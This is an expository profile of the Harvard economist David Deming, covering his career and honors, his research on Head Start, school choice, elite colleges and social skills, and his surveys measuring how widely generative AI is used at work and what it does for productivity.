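# David Deming: career and research of a Harvard labor and education economist

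## Education, academic posts and honors

David J. Deming is an American economist who studies education, skills and the labor market. He has been dean of Harvard College, Harvard's undergraduate college, since July 2025, and is a professor in the university's economics department and at the Harvard Kennedy School. For most of his career he studied schools and colleges, asking whether a preschool program or a better high school affects people years later. He then turned to the skills that employers pay for. Since 2024 he and his co-authors have also measured how many people use generative AI, such as ChatGPT, and what they use it for.

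Deming's career matters to the study of AI and jobs because of his earlier work. In a 2025 interview with him for the Hoover Institution, the economist Steven Davis remarked that many discussions of AI are "long on speculation and short on evidence." Deming came to the subject after some fifteen years of research on how people acquire skills and what they earn from them, and he already knew the government surveys and job databases needed to produce such evidence.

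### Training

Deming, a Nashville native, moved to Ohio at 15 and graduated from Ohio State University in 2002 with degrees in economics and political science. He earned a master's in public policy at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2005 and a doctorate in public policy at Harvard, through the Kennedy School's program, in 2010. His only economics degree is the one from Ohio State, which is a little unusual for someone who now holds an economics chair.

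His teachers, however, were economists of labor and education. Susan Dynarski was one of his dissertation advisers, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Early Career Award in Education Finance and Policy*. She and Deming published *The Lengthening of Childhood* in 2008, while he was still a student. A year later he published a solo article on Head Start, the federal preschool program for poor children. Lawrence Katz, a Harvard labor economist, also helped train him. *Lawrence Katz's Ph.D. Students* (2026) lists Deming among 257 people whose dissertation committees Katz joined or for whom he wrote job-market letters. The list includes several of Deming's later co-authors, among them David Autor, Raj Chetty, Lisa Kahn and Noam Yuchtman. Deming wrote about for-profit colleges with Katz and Claudia Goldin, another Harvard economist.

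### Posts at Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and MIT

Deming was an assistant professor of public policy and economics at Carnegie Mellon University in 2010–11. He then returned to Harvard to join its Graduate School of Education, where he rose from assistant to associate professor and, in May 2016, to full professor with tenure. In *Deming Named Professor of Education* (Anderson 2016), the school's dean, James Ryan, explained the promotion by singling out Deming's research on Head Start, the value of for-profit degrees and the effects of racial segregation in schools. On the same occasion, Deming argued that a high school education was no longer enough and that the country needed "a college movement for the 21st century." Later in 2016 he also became a professor at the Kennedy School, and he has held full professorships in both schools since.

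Tenure changed Deming's standing at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private US non-profit. Its affiliates keep their jobs at universities, and it circulates their working papers for comment before journals publish them. The network has more than 1,800 scholars, according to NBER's *Affiliated Scholars*. Program directors recommend new members each year after a call for nominations. Untenured scholars can join as faculty research fellows, appointed by NBER's president, while research associates must have tenure and board approval. Maryann Feldman, a professor at Arizona State University, told ASU News in *National Bureau of Economic Research names ASU public affairs professor* (2024) that her appointment would let her publish working papers and attend meetings several times a year.

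Deming became an NBER fellow in 2012, in the programs on education and children, and a research associate in 2016, according to an earlier *Short CV* (Deming, 2019). Promotion to research associate usually follows tenure. Of the 51 research associates that NBER (2025) announced, 49 had already been fellows, so the competitive selection in his case was the one in 2012. The affiliation matters for his AI research because much of it first appeared as NBER working papers. His first paper on the adoption of generative AI was still awaiting journal publication in April 2026.

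From 2017 to 2019 Deming directed the Kennedy School's program on inequality and social policy, where he had been a doctoral fellow. He then directed the Malcolm Wiener Center for Social Policy from 2019 to 2022. He succeeded David Ellwood, a former dean of the school, as Chaidez reported in *David Deming Named Faculty Director of Harvard Kennedy School Wiener Center*.

By then he was also academic dean, serving a three-year term from 2021 to 2024. An academic dean at the Kennedy School is responsible for faculty and academic affairs and ranks below the dean of the school. Deming shared the title with Suzanne Cooper, and his duties included overseeing faculty appointments and development, according to The Harvard Crimson. He had been a finalist for dean of the school in the search that led to Jeremy Weinstein's selection.

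Deming began teaching in Harvard College in 2018, with a course on the causes and consequences of inequality. From 2020 to 2025 he and his wife, Janine Santimauro, were faculty deans of Kirkland House, a residence for Harvard undergraduates after their first year. Harvard Gazette's *David Deming named Harvard College dean* credits them with building up the house's intramural sports and with "Kirkland Teaches Kirkland," an event at which students present their senior theses to their housemates. Deming had also spent three years in a senior administrative job before he took charge of the College.

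Deming spent 2024–25 on sabbatical from the Kennedy School as a visiting professor of economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). That academic year he also taught public economics in Harvard's economics department, which gave him a chair soon after.

Deming holds two named chairs at Harvard. Deming (2026), in *Short CV*, lists the William Henry Bloomberg professorship of economics from 2025 and the Isabelle and Scott Black professorship in public policy and economics, at the Kennedy School, from 2021. He has also been a professor at the education school since 2016. Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *David Deming* mentions only the Black chair, while Harvard Economics Department's *David Deming* gives the Bloomberg title. The Bloomberg chair, which he took up fifteen years after his doctorate, is his first permanent position in an economics department.

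### Three research organizations

Deming also helped set up or lead three organizations that supply data and partners for his research. The oldest is CLIMB (Collegiate Leaders in Increasing MoBility), which he founded with Chetty and John Friedman of Brown University. It is part of Opportunity Insights, a research group on economic mobility. CLIMB's researchers work with colleges and policymakers and use large datasets to find out which colleges move people up the income ladder and why. Deming has been a principal investigator there since 2017.

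Deming has co-led the Project on Workforce, which focuses on the transition from education to jobs, since 2020. It is a collaboration among the Wiener Center, the education school and a Harvard Business School project on the future of work. The Walmart Foundation gave it $2.25 million for 2022–26.

Deming started the Skills Lab with Ben Weidmann, a frequent co-author, to develop tests of "soft" skills such as teamwork and decision-making. People taking the tests perform tasks that require the skill, and researchers score how well they do. This avoids a weakness of questionnaires, on which people can simply describe themselves as good team players. Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture, gave the lab $1.5 million for 2022–24.

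### Honors

Deming received his first large award in 2013, when the William T. Grant Foundation named him a Scholar and gave him $350,000 for a five-year plan of research and mentoring, from 2013 to 2017. The program pairs early-career researchers with mentors to help them add a new method or discipline to the ones they know. Deming planned to study whether test-based accountability, the policy of rewarding or penalizing schools according to their students' test scores, affected how far students went in college and what they later earned. One of his two mentors, Jim Spillane of Northwestern University, was to teach him qualitative fieldwork, according to the William T. Grant Foundation's *The Long-Run Influence of School Accountability*. Fieldwork was a departure for Deming, who worked mostly with large administrative datasets.

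In 2015 the Association for Education Finance and Policy gave Deming its Early Career Award. The award is for scholars one to six years past the doctorate who have "exemplary early career trajectories" and whose research contributes substantially to the field.

In 2018, Deming received the David N. Kershaw Award and Prize from the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management. The association gives it every other year to someone under 40 who has made distinguished contributions to public policy. Earlier winners include Alan Krueger and Esther Duflo. The award is named for the first president of the research firm Mathematica, who died at 37. In Mathematica's *Harvard's David Deming Earns Prestigious David N. Kershaw Award* (2018), the association's president-elect, Matthew Stagner, praised Deming's research on education and training and cited CLIMB as an example of researchers helping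 to find practical solutions.

Deming won the Sherwin Rosen Prize in 2022, the honor that most clearly places him among labor economists. The Society of Labor Economists gives it for outstanding contributions to the field, and the rules in the society's *Sherwin Rosen Prize* limit it to work completed within about twelve years of the winner's first full-time job. Deming started at Carnegie Mellon in 2010, so his eligibility ended in the year he won. The prize therefore recognizes his work on schools, colleges and skills, and not his studies of generative AI, which began in 2024. Five of the ten winners from 2004 to 2024 are on Katz's list of students: Autor, Marianne Bertrand, Chetty, Deming and Rebecca Diamond.

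### Journals, columns and a newsletter

Deming was a coeditor of the *Journal of Human Resources* in 2016–17 and of the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* from 2018 to 2021, and an associate editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* from 2022 to 2025. In 2016 and 2017, the American Economic Association gave him its award for excellence in refereeing. He sat on the technical advisory committee of the Bureau of Labor Statistics from 2019 to 2022.

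He began writing regularly for a general audience in 2019, as one of several economists who took turns writing Economic View, a column in the Sunday business section of *The New York Times*. His subjects included the cost of free college tuition, the long-run pay of English majors, and automation, in a January 2020 column headlined "The Robots Are Coming. Prepare for Trouble." The newspaper later dropped Economic View because, according to Deming (2023), it blurred the line between news and opinion. From October 2023 he wrote for *The Atlantic*, mostly about higher education, including admissions, inequality at elite institutions, and the public backlash against college. One article, "Break Up Big Econ," criticized his own discipline.

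Between the two, in July 2023, Deming launched a Substack newsletter, Forked Lightning, to give readers his own assessment of research on education, economics and the future of work. He told Davis in the Hoover Institution interview that the name comes from "Do Not Go Gentle into That Good Night," which his favorite poet, Dylan Thomas, wrote as his father was dying. The wise men in the poem resist death because their words "forked no lightning." Deming reads the line as being about people who know a great deal, never put it to use, and regret it at the end of their lives. He wanted his own knowledge to have some effect outside the university.

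### How he gathers evidence

Deming's research uses natural experiments, controlled experiments, surveys and a database called O*NET. In a natural experiment, a rule, lottery or accident that the researcher didn't arrange sorts similar people into different treatments. If a popular school admits applicants by lottery, the winners and losers differ at the start only by luck, so a later gap in their earnings or arrests probably comes from the school. In a controlled experiment, the researchers sort people themselves, usually at random, as when they assign people to teams and compare the results. Both methods are used to find causes. A representative survey measures how common something is, and it works only if the people who answer resemble the whole population. The respondents to an online poll open to anyone, which statisticians call a convenience sample, may not. Researchers can make such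 a sample more representative by setting quotas for age, sex and other traits, and by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. O*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks and skills in each occupation. Economists who know only a person's occupation, such as nurse or machinist, can use it to estimate how much mathematics, routine work or dealing with people the job involves. They can also track how the mix changes across the economy as some occupations grow and others shrink.

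## Research on schools, colleges and workplace skills

### Preschool and public schools

Head Start enrolls poor children, so a simple comparison with other children would make the program look worse than it is. In *Early Childhood Intervention and Life-Cycle Skill Development* (2009), Deming therefore compared siblings, one of whom had attended Head Start while another had gone to a different preschool or to none. Siblings share parents and usually a home, so family background can't easily explain a gap between them. He used a national survey that follows the children of women who were aged 14 to 22 in 1979. His main outcome was an index that averaged six measures of early adulthood: finishing high school, trying college, teenage parenthood, being out of work and school, trouble with the law, and poor health.

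The Head Start children scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on this index than siblings who had no preschool. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) That is about a third of the gap between children from median-income families and those from the poorest quarter. Their gains on school tests, however, had mostly faded by ages 11 to 14.

The main limitation is that the result may not apply to children born later. Pages, Lukes and colleagues (2019), in *Elusive Longer-Run Impacts of Head Start*, first followed Deming's 1,251 children for ten more years. The gain on the index fell to 0.17 standard deviations. Head Start children had completed 0.3 more years of schooling than their siblings but showed no clear advantage in college graduation or earnings. The researchers then applied Deming's method to 2,144 children from later birth cohorts and found an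 effect of −0.15 standard deviations. With all the cohorts combined, the effect was close to zero.

The estimated effect may have changed sign because staying at home had become a better alternative to Head Start. The survey follows the children of one generation of women, so the later children had older mothers, with a median age of 28 instead of 20, and better-off homes. Later children who skipped preschool scored half a standard deviation higher on the index than their counterparts in Deming's group, while later Head Start children scored only 0.22 standard deviations higher than theirs. Deming had suggested in 2009 that children of young mothers might gain more because Head Start also offers services to parents. On that explanation, one would expect the program to do less for children from more advantaged homes, but Pages and colleagues found no sign that it did.

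Critics have also questioned sibling comparisons in general. These comparisons rely on families that sent some of their children to a program but not others, and such families may be unusual. When Pages and colleagues reweighted Deming's sample to correct for this, the effects on high school graduation and health shrank, though the overall index changed little. Siblings may also learn from each other, which would hide part of the benefit. Deming tested for this by checking whether Head Start helped younger siblings more than firstborns, and he found little evidence of it.

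Jung and Ho (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Does Head Start Create Lasting Benefits in Disadvantaged Children?* They found that Head Start children were 11 percentage points more likely to enroll in college than their siblings, compared with 6 points in Deming's data, and found no significant effect on crime. But they studied the same cohorts as Deming, so their result doesn't resolve the doubt about later ones. The 2009 finding looks fairly solid for the children he studied but is a weak basis for claims about Head Start today.

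*Better Schools, Less Crime?* (Deming, 2011) uses school lotteries in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, a large North Carolina district, to study the effect of schools on crime. The district stopped busing students for racial balance after a court ruling and let families choose schools for the fall of 2002. It held lotteries for schools with too many applicants. Deming compared winners and losers of the same lottery, so differences in which families chose a school would not bias the results. He matched applicants to arrest and incarceration records through 2009. Admission depended on the draw for 4,211 middle and high school applicants, but the crime results cover only the roughly 2,100 boys because few girls were arrested.

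Deming also used the boys' earlier test scores, behavior, neighborhoods and demographics to predict each boy's risk of arrest. Nearly all the benefit went to the fifth of boys with the highest risk, who committed about 50 percent less crime if they won the lottery. Among these boys, high school applicants who lost averaged 0.77 felony arrests, compared with 0.43 for winners. In the middle school group, losers spent an average of 55.5 days in jail or prison, compared with 17.2 for winners, although Deming had incarceration records only for Black males.

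Most of the difference appeared after the boys had left their chosen schools, so the schools did more than keep them off the streets. Test scores didn't change. Winners had moved roughly from one of the district's worst schools to an average one. Deming's rough calculations suggested that better schooling mattered more in high school and better peers mattered more in middle school, but he couldn't confirm this with his data.

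The lottery evidence is limited to families who applied. Some may have wanted to get a son away from particular friends, and a new school could help those boys more than others. Comparing winners with losers also doesn't show what happens to students who never applied. Ed Post described a later study of 10,000 Charlotte boys who were in fifth grade between 2005 and 2008. Lottery winners again had fewer arrests, but crime rose overall, and the harm fell on boys who hadn't entered the lottery. These results contradict Deming's expectation that school choice would reduce crime on balance, but they support his 2011 warning that extending his results beyond the applicants was "speculative."

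### Selective colleges

Graduates of elite private colleges do well, but these colleges choose applicants who were likely to do well anyway, rather than admitting students by lottery. In the first post of his newsletter, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *David J. Deming now has a Substack* (2023), Deming asked whether these colleges improve students' outcomes or are "merely cream-skimming."

To answer the question, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, studied the "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the eight in the Ivy League plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). They linked internal admissions files from several of these colleges to test scores and federal tax records, then compared applicants whom a college admitted from its waitlist with those it left there. About a tenth of applicants were waitlisted, and 3.3 percent of those got in. Colleges often use these late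 places to balance a class, for instance to fill a gap in the orchestra, and such reasons have little to do with an applicant's future earnings.

Still, a college might pick the most promising people on its waitlist. To check, Chetty and colleagues looked at what other Ivy-Plus colleges thought of the same applicants. Call the first college A and another one B. The test is the difference between two probabilities:

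P(B admits, given that A admits) − P(B admits, given that A rejects)

If college A had chosen the stronger applicants from its waitlist, college B should have admitted them at a higher rate than the ones A rejected. Among all applicants, those admitted by one college in the regular rounds had a 50 percent chance of admission at another, compared with less than 10 percent for those it rejected. Among waitlisted applicants, the difference was about zero. The researchers limited B to colleges that students generally ranked below A, because a college may pass over a waitlisted applicant who already has a better offer.

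The test works only if the colleges value similar qualities. If A looked for mathematical talent and B for artistic talent, and both talents helped people later, A could be choosing stronger applicants without B noticing. The researchers couldn't rule this out completely, but the traits they could observe tended to help applicants at all the colleges. They also found that the waitlist favored children of alumni and of the richest 1 percent. Dropping these applicants and recruited athletes barely changed the results.

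In the raw comparison, attending an Ivy-Plus college raised the chance of being in the top 1 percent of earners at age 33 by about 5 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise because few of the applicants had reached 33, so the researchers predicted later earnings from each person's employer or graduate school at 25. This gave a more precise estimate of 2.5 points. But many rejected applicants had gone to another excellent college. For applicants whose alternative was about as good as a leading state university, the predicted gain was 4.6 points.

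In the published version, going to an Ivy-Plus college instead of the average flagship public college raises a student's chance of reaching the top 1 percent of earners by 50 percent. The estimate in the 2023 working paper was 60 percent. Attendance also nearly doubles the chance of going to an elite graduate school and almost triples the chance of working at a prestigious firm. The main weakness of the earnings result is that it relies on predictions from people's first years of work. The result also applies to applicants near the margin of admission, who may differ from a college's strongest admits.

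Attending these colleges hardly changed average earnings, which bears on an old dispute. In 2002, the economists Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger compared students who had been admitted to similar colleges but chose different ones, and found that attending a more selective college made little difference to average earnings. Chetty and colleagues repeated that method on their own data and also found little effect on the average, but a large effect on the chance of reaching the very top. This is a good reply because two different methods give the same answer on the same students. It supports Dale and Krueger's finding about average earnings, while showing that the average misses the colleges' effect at the very top.

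The admissions files also show that children from the top 1 percent by income are more than twice as likely to attend an Ivy-Plus college as middle-class children with comparable test scores. Two-thirds of that gap comes from admissions decisions that favor alumni families, athletes and applicants with strong non-academic ratings. None of these three advantages is associated with greater success after college, whereas higher SAT and ACT scores are.

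### Social skills and changing jobs

These studies follow people into adulthood to measure the effects of school or college. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) instead asks which skills employers reward. To explain why getting along with people would make anyone more productive, Deming borrowed an idea from the theory of international trade. Two countries gain by specializing in what each does relatively well and trading the results, unless shipping costs cancel the gain. Coworkers can "trade tasks" in the same way, but they lose time and work to explaining, misunderstanding and redoing things, which reduces the gain as shipping costs do for countries. Social skills reduce that loss.

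An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Ana and Ben write reports, each of which needs one chart and one page of text. In an hour Ana can make six charts or three pages, and Ben can make two charts or two pages. Ana is faster at both, but her lead is larger in charts. Working alone for nine hours, Ana finishes 18 reports and Ben nine, for a total of 27. If they trade, Ben spends all nine hours writing and produces 18 pages, while Ana makes 30 charts in five hours and writes 12 pages in the other four. Together they finish 30 reports.

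That assumes perfect coordination. Suppose instead that each of them has a social-skill score between 0 and 1, and that the share of Ben's pages Ana can use is the product of their scores. If both score 0.9, she can use 81 percent. After she rearranges her day to make up for the loss, the pair finishes 27.7 reports, slightly more than they would working apart. If Ben's score falls to 0.8, she can use only 72 percent and the total drops to 26.6, so they would do better working apart, even though Ben writes as fast as before.

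Deming's model has a continuous range of tasks, so workers trade some and keep others to themselves. With two workers whose social skills are S₁ and S₂, the share of tasks they don't trade is

−ln(S₁ × S₂) / θ

where θ measures how sharply their relative strengths differ from task to task. (The formula holds as long as they trade at least some tasks.) If θ is 1, scores of 0.9 and 0.9 leave 21 percent of tasks untraded, and scores of 0.9 and 0.8 leave 33 percent. Doubling θ halves both figures. Deming argued that θ is higher in less routine work, where tasks vary more and people have more to gain from specializing. The model therefore predicts that social skills pay best in non-routine jobs. It also predicts that they are worth more to people with high cognitive skill, who have more output to trade.

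Deming used O*NET to rate how much each occupation depends on coordination, negotiation, persuasion and reading other people's reactions. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labor force. Jobs requiring a lot of mathematics but less social interaction, including many in science and engineering, shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and wages grew especially strongly in jobs that required both mathematics and social interaction. In a 2016 draft, Deming had estimated the growth of social jobs at nearly 10 points.

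To find out whether sociable people earn more than otherwise similar people, which job counts can't show, Deming compared two national surveys of young people, begun in 1979 and 1997. The reward for social skills was much larger in the 2000s than in the mid-1980s and 1990s. His measures of those skills were rough, though, relying on people's own accounts of how outgoing they were and, in the older survey, their participation in clubs and sports. Neither survey tested how well people worked with others, which isn't the same as being outgoing.

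NBER's summary of the study, titled *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, described non-routine interaction as central to the human advantage over machines. It added that the growing importance of social skills might help explain why gender gaps in education and earnings have narrowed and, in some cases, reversed. The wage comparison doesn't establish this possible link to gender gaps.

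Technical skills go out of date. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), Deming and Kadeem Noray used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly the skills in each occupation changed. (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.) In their account, a worker's pay depends on how fast he or she learns on the job compared with how fast existing skills become outdated. Where skills change fast, experience is worth less and earnings grow more slowly.

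Graduates in computer science, engineering and business therefore start with a large pay advantage that shrinks as they get older, and many move to slower-changing occupations. In an earlier version of the study, the advantage for applied STEM degrees fell by more than half in the first decade of work. Job advertisements are a limited measure because they list what employers ask for, which may differ from what workers do. People also choose their majors, so part of the pattern may reflect who studies engineering and who later leaves it.

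### Experiments with teams

Deming's social-skills study lacked a direct measure of social skills. In *Team Players* (2021), he and Weidmann used random assignment to identify how much each person contributed to a team's success. They first tested each participant alone, on cognitive ability and on the kinds of problems the teams would later solve. They then randomly assigned everyone to several small teams in turn and used the members' individual scores to predict how well each team should do.

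A single team may do better than predicted because of luck or another member. But if a person's teams consistently do better than predicted, with different teammates each time, that person is probably the reason. Random assignment matters because people who choose their own teammates might pick good ones.

Some people consistently raised their teams' performance above the prediction. They scored higher on a test of identifying emotions from photographs of eyes, but they didn't differ noticeably in IQ, personality, education or gender. Weidmann and Deming combined the eye-test score and each person's effect on their team into one measure of social skill, and found that social skill improved team performance about as much as IQ did. They also found some evidence that team players got their teammates to try harder. However, the participants were strangers working on short laboratory problems,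 so the results may not apply to offices, where friendships, grudges and promotions can also affect teamwork.

"How Do You Find a Good Manager?", which Deming lists as forthcoming in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, extends the method by repeatedly assigning managers to teams at random. A good manager had about twice as much effect on a team's results as a good worker. People who volunteered to manage did worse than managers chosen at random, partly because they overrated their social skills.

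### Comparing the evidence

The evidence that employers pay for social skills, and that teams work better because of them, is stronger than the evidence that schools build them. In Charlotte, boys' lives changed although their test scores didn't, and among the Head Start children Deming studied, the adult gains outlasted most of the test-score gains. Something other than tested knowledge must have contributed. But neither study measured social skills, and the cause could equally have been different friends, steadier habits or more years in school.

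In the college study, test scores predicted later success among Ivy-Plus applicants, but non-academic ratings didn't. This doesn't quite contradict the research on social skills. Students earn those ratings through activities and recommendations, which students at private high schools are better placed to collect, and the ratings are a poor measure of the ability that Weidmann and Deming studied. But the result does mean that "non-academic" qualities can't all count as social skills, and that cognitive skill remains valuable even where nearly everyone has a lot of it.

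These effects also can't be ranked by size. A shift in an index of adult outcomes, a drop in arrests, a growing share of jobs and a better team score have no common unit, and they come from very different groups of people. To connect them, researchers would have to assign students to a program at random, test their teamwork before and after, and then follow their pay for a decade or more, and none of Deming's studies does all of this.

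## How he came to study AI and work

### From economic history to a survey

Deming wrote about AI for several years before he measured how many people used it. In 2019 he and twelve coauthors, including Autor and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, published "Toward Understanding the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Labor" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They argued that nobody could forecast AI's effect on jobs with much confidence, partly because economists had poor data on how the work within each occupation was changing. In a January 2020 *New York Times* column on automation in retail, Deming wrote that he expected some shop jobs to survive AI but wanted the country to plan for losing others.

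In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), Deming, Ong and former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers used records going back to 1880. They found that the mix of occupations changed less between 1990 and 2017 than in any earlier period, because earlier shifts, such as the move out of farming, had been so large. Change then seemed to speed up, and retail sales employment fell by a quarter in a decade. They thought AI might eventually matter as much as steam power or electricity, but those technologies took decades to reshape the job market, so it was too early to judge.

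Deming couldn't learn from history how many people were already using AI. Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt University could find out because they already ran a national labor survey. The three economists tried out questions on generative AI in June 2024 and ran the first full version in August.

Deming had been in the "AI skeptic" camp, doubting that generative AI would bring the US economy sizable benefits anytime soon, according to WBHM's *Americans are using AI at fairly high rates*, an NPR story from that fall. The survey's numbers made him think that "AI is gonna be a bigger deal than I would've thought." He was less definite in Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs* (2024), recalling that he had read both that AI was mostly hype and that it was the next big thing, and wanted to know which was true. When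 he asked people to guess the result, other professors usually guessed too low and his students guessed too high.

### How the survey works

The Real-Time Population Survey is an online questionnaire for Americans aged 18 to 64, which Bick and Blandin started in 2020 to follow the labor market during the pandemic. It copies the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly government survey behind the unemployment rate. Respondents answer the CPS questions about jobs, hours and pay in the same order and, where practical, with the same wording, at about the same time as the government's respondents. The questions about AI come afterward.

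Qualtrics, a commercial firm, recruits about 5,000 respondents each quarter from a panel of 15 million people who have signed up to take surveys. Respondents earn between $1.65 and $2.75 each, according to *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025). Because this is a convenience sample, the researchers set quotas and weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey (CPS). Because their survey copies the CPS, they can also compare traits for which they set no quota. Even before weighting, the two surveys had similar distributions of weekly earnings and similar shares of people in each type of occupation.

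People who take online surveys for money might still be unusually keen on technology, so the team put its AI questions into a second online survey, which Davis, Deming's interviewer at the Hoover Institution, helps run. In that survey, 40.7 percent of people used AI, compared with 39.6 percent in the original. The similar result eases concerns about Qualtrics more than concerns about online surveys in general. A better test is a Pew Research Center survey that selected home addresses at random and included people without internet access. In February 2024, 27 percent of Pew's respondents under 65 had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 29 percent of Deming's later that year. Because the surveys were at least six months apart, their results agree less closely than these figures suggest.

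The survey defines generative AI, names a few products, and asks employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The CPS asked almost the same question about computers in 1984, so the team could compare the two technologies.

### Adoption rates since 2024

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) reported in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that 39 percent of working-age adults used generative AI. In the combined August and November surveys, 27 percent of workers used it for their jobs, and 9 percent did so every workday. Two years after ChatGPT's release, generative AI had spread through workplaces about as fast as the personal computer, which 25 percent of workers used in 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC. It had spread much faster outside work, where 34 percent of adults used it, compared with 5 percent for the PC.

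The comparison depends on the launch date chosen for each technology. The researchers chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT for the first mass-market product of each technology. Starting in 1977, when the Apple II came out, would make PC adoption look even slower. AI was also easier to adopt at first, because a PC was expensive, while anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT for free. Bick and colleagues pointed out that similar adoption rates therefore don't imply similar benefits.

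The team later changed the order of its questions and revised the 2024 results upward. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a series from the public tracker that Bick, Blandin and Deming launched in November 2025, now gives an August 2024 rate of 44.6 percent. By May 2026 the rate had reached 61.8 percent. Comparing that figure with the original 39 percent overstates the growth by about five points. Use at work rose from 33.3 to 45.2 percent over the same period, according to their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Outside work, the rate in May 2026 was 55 percent.

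More people are using AI at work, but it is less clear that each of them is using it more. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of all work hours in which people used AI grew from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, and says existing users are relying on it more. But *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that the average user's weekly hours with AI at work had stayed flat since November 2024. Most of the growth therefore seems to come from new users.

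Gallup also found rising use at work, while a survey by Hartley and colleagues found a decline, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Surveys of employers give much lower figures. About 18 percent of firms used AI at the end of 2025, compared with about 41 percent of workers, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The two rates measure different things, since a firm of five people counts as much as a firm of 5,000 in the rate for firms. Deming explains the gap by saying that much of the use is "under the radar," as when an employee drafts an email with ChatGPT and doesn't mention it.

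In *Mind the Gap* (March 2026), Deming, Bick, Blandin and two other economists compared AI adoption in the United States and Europe. They found that adoption varies widely between countries and firms and depends partly on how firms manage their workers, according to the Harvard Project on Workforce's *AI & the Future of Work*.

### The productivity estimate

In November 2024 the survey asked AI users how many more hours they would have needed the previous week to do the same work without AI. On average they reported saving 5.4 percent of their hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the average saving was 1.4 percent of hours.

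Bick and colleagues turned this into an estimate for the whole economy. An hour saved by a highly paid worker should add more output than an hour saved by a low-paid one, so they weighted the hours by pay:

gain in output ≈ labor share × (pay-weighted hours saved ÷ pay-weighted hours worked)

AI users earn more than average, so weighting by pay raised the savings from 1.4 to 1.9 percent. Workers receive 57 percent of production costs, and the rest goes to equipment and buildings. Multiplying the savings by this labor share gives a gain of 1.1 percent.

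The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu had made a similar calculation without survey data in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He took expert judgments that AI could affect about 20 percent of work and assumed that using it would be profitable in 23 percent of that, which gives 4.6 percent. To compare the two calculations, Bick and colleagues also estimated the share of work hours in which people used AI. Respondents had given ranges, so they calculated a minimum and a maximum for each person. For example, someone who worked 40 hours over five days and used AI on two to four of those days, for 15 minutes to an hour a day, used it for at least 30 minutes (1.3 percent of the week) and at most four hours (10 percent). The researchers took the midpoint and again weighted by pay.

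| | Bick and colleagues | Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 5.7% (survey) | 4.6% (expert judgments) |
| Gain in that work | 33% (reported time savings) | 27% (experiments) |
| Labor share | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gain for the economy | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| When | At late-2024 levels of use | Over ten years |

The researchers calculated the 33 percent by dividing the 1.9 percent of hours saved by the 5.7 percent of hours spent with AI. It is close to the 27 percent that experiments had found, which suggests that people weren't wildly exaggerating their savings. But this check is weaker than it looks, because the 5.7 percent is a midpoint weighted by pay, and it lies above the whole unweighted range of 1.3 to 5.4 percent. The 1.1 percent doesn't depend on that midpoint, but it does depend on people's guesses about the time they saved.

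Deming told the Hoover Institution that 1.1 percent was closer to an upper bound for what would appear in official statistics. If a boss wants a memo in two days, and an employee uses AI to write it in two hours and goes to the bar, the employee is better off but the firm produces no more than before. Official figures have shown little gain so far. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* reports that total factor productivity, the output growth that increases in labor and capital don't explain, rose only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, after an adjustment for how intensively firms used both.

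In the longer run the estimate could be too low, because it assumes firms will keep working as they do now. Deming compared today's AI to early steam tractors, which were heavy and kept breaking down, so farmers who bought one still needed their horses. Farms changed much more once smaller, more versatile tractors could replace the horses altogether.

### Acemoglu's objection

Acemoglu told NPR in 2024 that the survey "does not distinguish fundamentally productive uses of generative AI from occasional/frivolous uses." He said he would have to count himself as a user because AI text now appears in his search results, though it has no effect on his work. He thinks large gains require firms to reorganize production and invest in their workers' skills.

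Deming answered that about a quarter of people use AI for work in any given week. He didn't expect a revolution either. His first rough estimate, which combined the survey with five experiments, was a productivity gain of between 0.125 and 0.875 percent. He thought this was worth having in an economy whose productivity had been growing by about 1.5 percent a year. The two economists' estimates were close, and they disagreed mainly about how impressive the numbers were.

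The question about time savings came after this exchange and answers part of the objection, since someone who only plays with ChatGPT should report saving little. But the lowest choice that Bick and colleagues listed in 2025 was "less than 1 additional hour," so respondents could not report that AI had saved them no time or slowed them down. Deming's tractor comparison shows that he largely agrees with Acemoglu on the need to reorganize firms.

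### Chat records

Surveys depend on what people remember and choose to report. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2025), Deming worked with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and holds the records of what people type into it. Of the seven authors, he was the only one without a position there. Software sorted a sample of conversations by topic, and none of the researchers read the messages. This protected users' privacy but made the sorting hard for outsiders to check, and OpenAI had an interest in the results.

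By July 2025 about a tenth of the world's adults were using ChatGPT. More than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Writing was the most common use at work, as it was in Deming's survey. The study excluded accounts that companies buy for their employees, so it probably understates use at work.

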